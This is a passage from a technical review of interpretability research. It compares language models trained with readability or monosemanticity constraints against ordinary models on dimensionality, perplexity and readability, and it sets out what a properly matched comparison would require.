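| Sparse rotation | 9 of 9 | 30 (17–56) | 26.0% | 19.2 |
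| Dense rotation | 7 of 8 | 54 (42–64) | 25.7% | 19.3 |
| Every layer aligned | 6 of 15 | 14 (9–21) | 25.8% | 19.5 |

The models with dense rotations had more than twice the dimensionality of ordinary ones but performed no better. The smaller difference between sparse rotation and ordinary training could easily be due to chance. A range of 17 to 56 over nine runs suggests a standard deviation of about 13. If ordinary models vary as much, reliably detecting a difference of 6 would take about 75 runs of each kind.

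The models in the last row are the closest to models trained for readability, because the penalty makes each layer's activity easier to read as a prediction of the next token. They had about ten fewer dimensions than ordinary models and performed almost as well, but Oskin found that they arrived at their answers very differently. Their MLP blocks added about 9,100 to the score of the predicted token, and their attention blocks subtracted about 8,100. In ordinary models, the MLP blocks added about 255 and the attention blocks contributed almost nothing. The similar performance therefore doesn't show that the extra ten dimensions in ordinary models are unnecessary.

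The penalty had therefore changed the whole computation, which neither the benchmarks nor the participation ratio could show. Oskin also warns that the lost dimensions might matter in larger models or on other tasks. The penalty does not constrain neurons to be monosemantic, since a layer that is easy to decode into tokens can still consist of polysemantic neurons.

In *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, Ratzon and Barak (2025) trained small networks to predict where a move would lead in a simple environment. Networks trained on long moves developed representations with far fewer dimensions than networks trained only on short ones. A solution for long moves also works for short ones, so a network can predict short moves perfectly with either representation.

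### Collapsed models that look readable

The following month, Oskin (2026) reported in *Through the Looking Glass* that failed training runs can look more interpretable than successful ones. The readability score measures how well a neuron's input weights reveal what it responds to. For each neuron, Oskin used the weights to predict the eight tokens that would activate it most, then counted how many were among the actual top eight.

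Eight models differed only in their random starting point and the order of their training data. Five trained successfully and three did not.

| | Successful runs | Failed runs |
|---|---|---|
| Perplexity | 19.0–19.7 | 21.6–39.5 |
| Readability score | 34–38% | 41–49% |
| Participation ratio | 98–107 | 30–46 |

Every failed model scored higher than every successful one. Two of the failed models had almost collapsed onto a single direction in one layer, with participation ratios of 2.2 and 1.1. Oskin explains that a collapsed representation is easier to predict because it contains less variety. These ratios are much higher than those in the August study because they describe each token's average activation across many texts, so the two sets are not comparable.

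A constraint could damage a model in a way that makes its neurons look more readable and its activity take up fewer dimensions. A researcher who ignored the loss might then conclude that the constraint had removed only what the model didn't need. Comparing models with the same loss guards against this mistake. Researchers also need several runs with the constraint and several without it, because random starting points alone can produce large differences in dimensionality. They should use only the loss to decide which runs have failed, and do so before looking at readability, because a collapsed run could otherwise look like the best result.

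Discarding failed runs can introduce its own bias. In the August study, all nine runs with a sparse rotation succeeded, compared with five of nine ordinary runs, so the remaining ordinary models were more heavily selected. Reporting the failure rate at least lets readers see this difference.

The September study also comes closest to a matched test of a change made for readability. The ordinary models used GeLU, whose output falls and then rises as its input increases. About 60% of inputs lay in the range where the output falls, which makes a neuron's weights a poor guide to its behaviour. Oskin trained other models with a sigmoid, whose output always rises.

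Five of eight sigmoid runs succeeded, with perplexities between 19.3 and 19.4, within the range of the ordinary models. Their readability scores were between 67% and 71%, about twice as high as before. The participation ratios of the four best runs were between 109 and 114, so by this measure the models had not become simpler. Accuracy on LAMBADA may have been about one percentage point lower, but there were too few runs to establish such a small difference. ReLU raised readability even more but made perplexity about 10% worse.

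This is good evidence that readability can improve without a loss of dimensions. But the score measures whether a neuron's weights predict its strongest tokens, not whether those tokens share a concept. The sigmoid models also had a second change, since their attention heads passed values through a sigmoid too. Collapse doesn't explain every high score either. One failed sigmoid run kept a normal participation ratio but scored higher than all the successful ones, and Oskin has no explanation for it.

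The participation ratio is easy to misestimate. Measurement noise usually spreads over all dimensions and raises the ratio. If activity has a variance of 1 in 10 directions, adding noise with a variance of 0.01 in all 768 dimensions raises the ratio from 10 to 30. Using too few samples lowers it. For normally distributed activity spread evenly over 768 dimensions, 1,000 samples give a ratio of about 434 instead of 768. Oskin checked for noise by splitting the texts into two halves and keeping only the variation that both halves shared. This changed each run's ratio by less than 1, even though the noise differed between runs by a factor of 700.

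### What a matched comparison needs

A direct test would train several models with a monosemanticity constraint and several without it, all on the same data. Both groups should have the same average loss, and their predictions should also agree on rare kinds of text, where a missing feature would matter most. This can be hard to arrange because, for example, weight-sparse models need far more compute to reach the same loss, so an ordinary model with the same loss may have layers of a different width. Width limits the participation ratio, so a difference in width could by itself make the ratios differ.

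The researchers would then count dimensions in every layer, since activity that disappears from one layer may appear in another. In each layer they would measure the residual stream, attention outputs, MLP activations and any side channel. They would train SAEs with identical settings on activations of the same scale, and report $F$ together with the size and participation ratio of the reconstruction error.

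If the constrained models had fewer dimensions everywhere, including in the error, the ordinary models probably didn't need the extra ones. If the readable units had fewer dimensions but the error or a side channel had more, researchers could remove the activity there and see whether the model's predictions got worse.

Existing studies have done parts of this:

| Study | Change in training | Matched performance | Layers | Dimensions of the SAE error |
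|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bereska and colleagues | Dropout, adversarial training | No | Several | Not measured |
| Oskin, August | Rotations, alignment with the output | Yes | All 12 | Not measured |
| Oskin, September | Sigmoid activation | Yes | First five | Not measured |

Yan, Xiang and colleagues (2024), in *Encourage or Inhibit Monosemanticity?*, fine-tuned Llama 2 on human preferences with an added penalty that made activations less correlated. Unlike the earlier changes, this one was meant to make each unit stand for one concept. Activations for different inputs became less similar, and the model also followed the preferences better. This suggests that such a constraint could make activity more varied instead of reducing its dimensionality.

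But Yan and colleagues did not measure the participation ratio or $F$. Their main measure of monosemanticity is based on the cosine similarity between activations for different inputs, which stays the same if all the activations are rotated. Such a rotation can turn neurons that respond to one concept into neurons that respond to several, so the measure can't establish that individual neurons became more monosemantic.

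Nobody appears to have published the full comparison for a language model trained to be monosemantic. The SoLU models would be good candidates because they already match ordinary models in performance, and Bereska and colleagues suggest using SoLU in future experiments on superposition. Researchers would have to measure effective dimensionality both before and after the extra LayerNorm. Suppose half of all texts activate one of two strong features, with a length of 3.8 after SoLU, and the rest activate one of eight weak features, with a length of 0.5. If all ten directions are perpendicular and the average activation is zero, the participation ratio is 2.1. After a LayerNorm makes all the vectors equally long, the ratio is 6.4. A researcher who measured only before the LayerNorm would almost completely miss the eight weak features.
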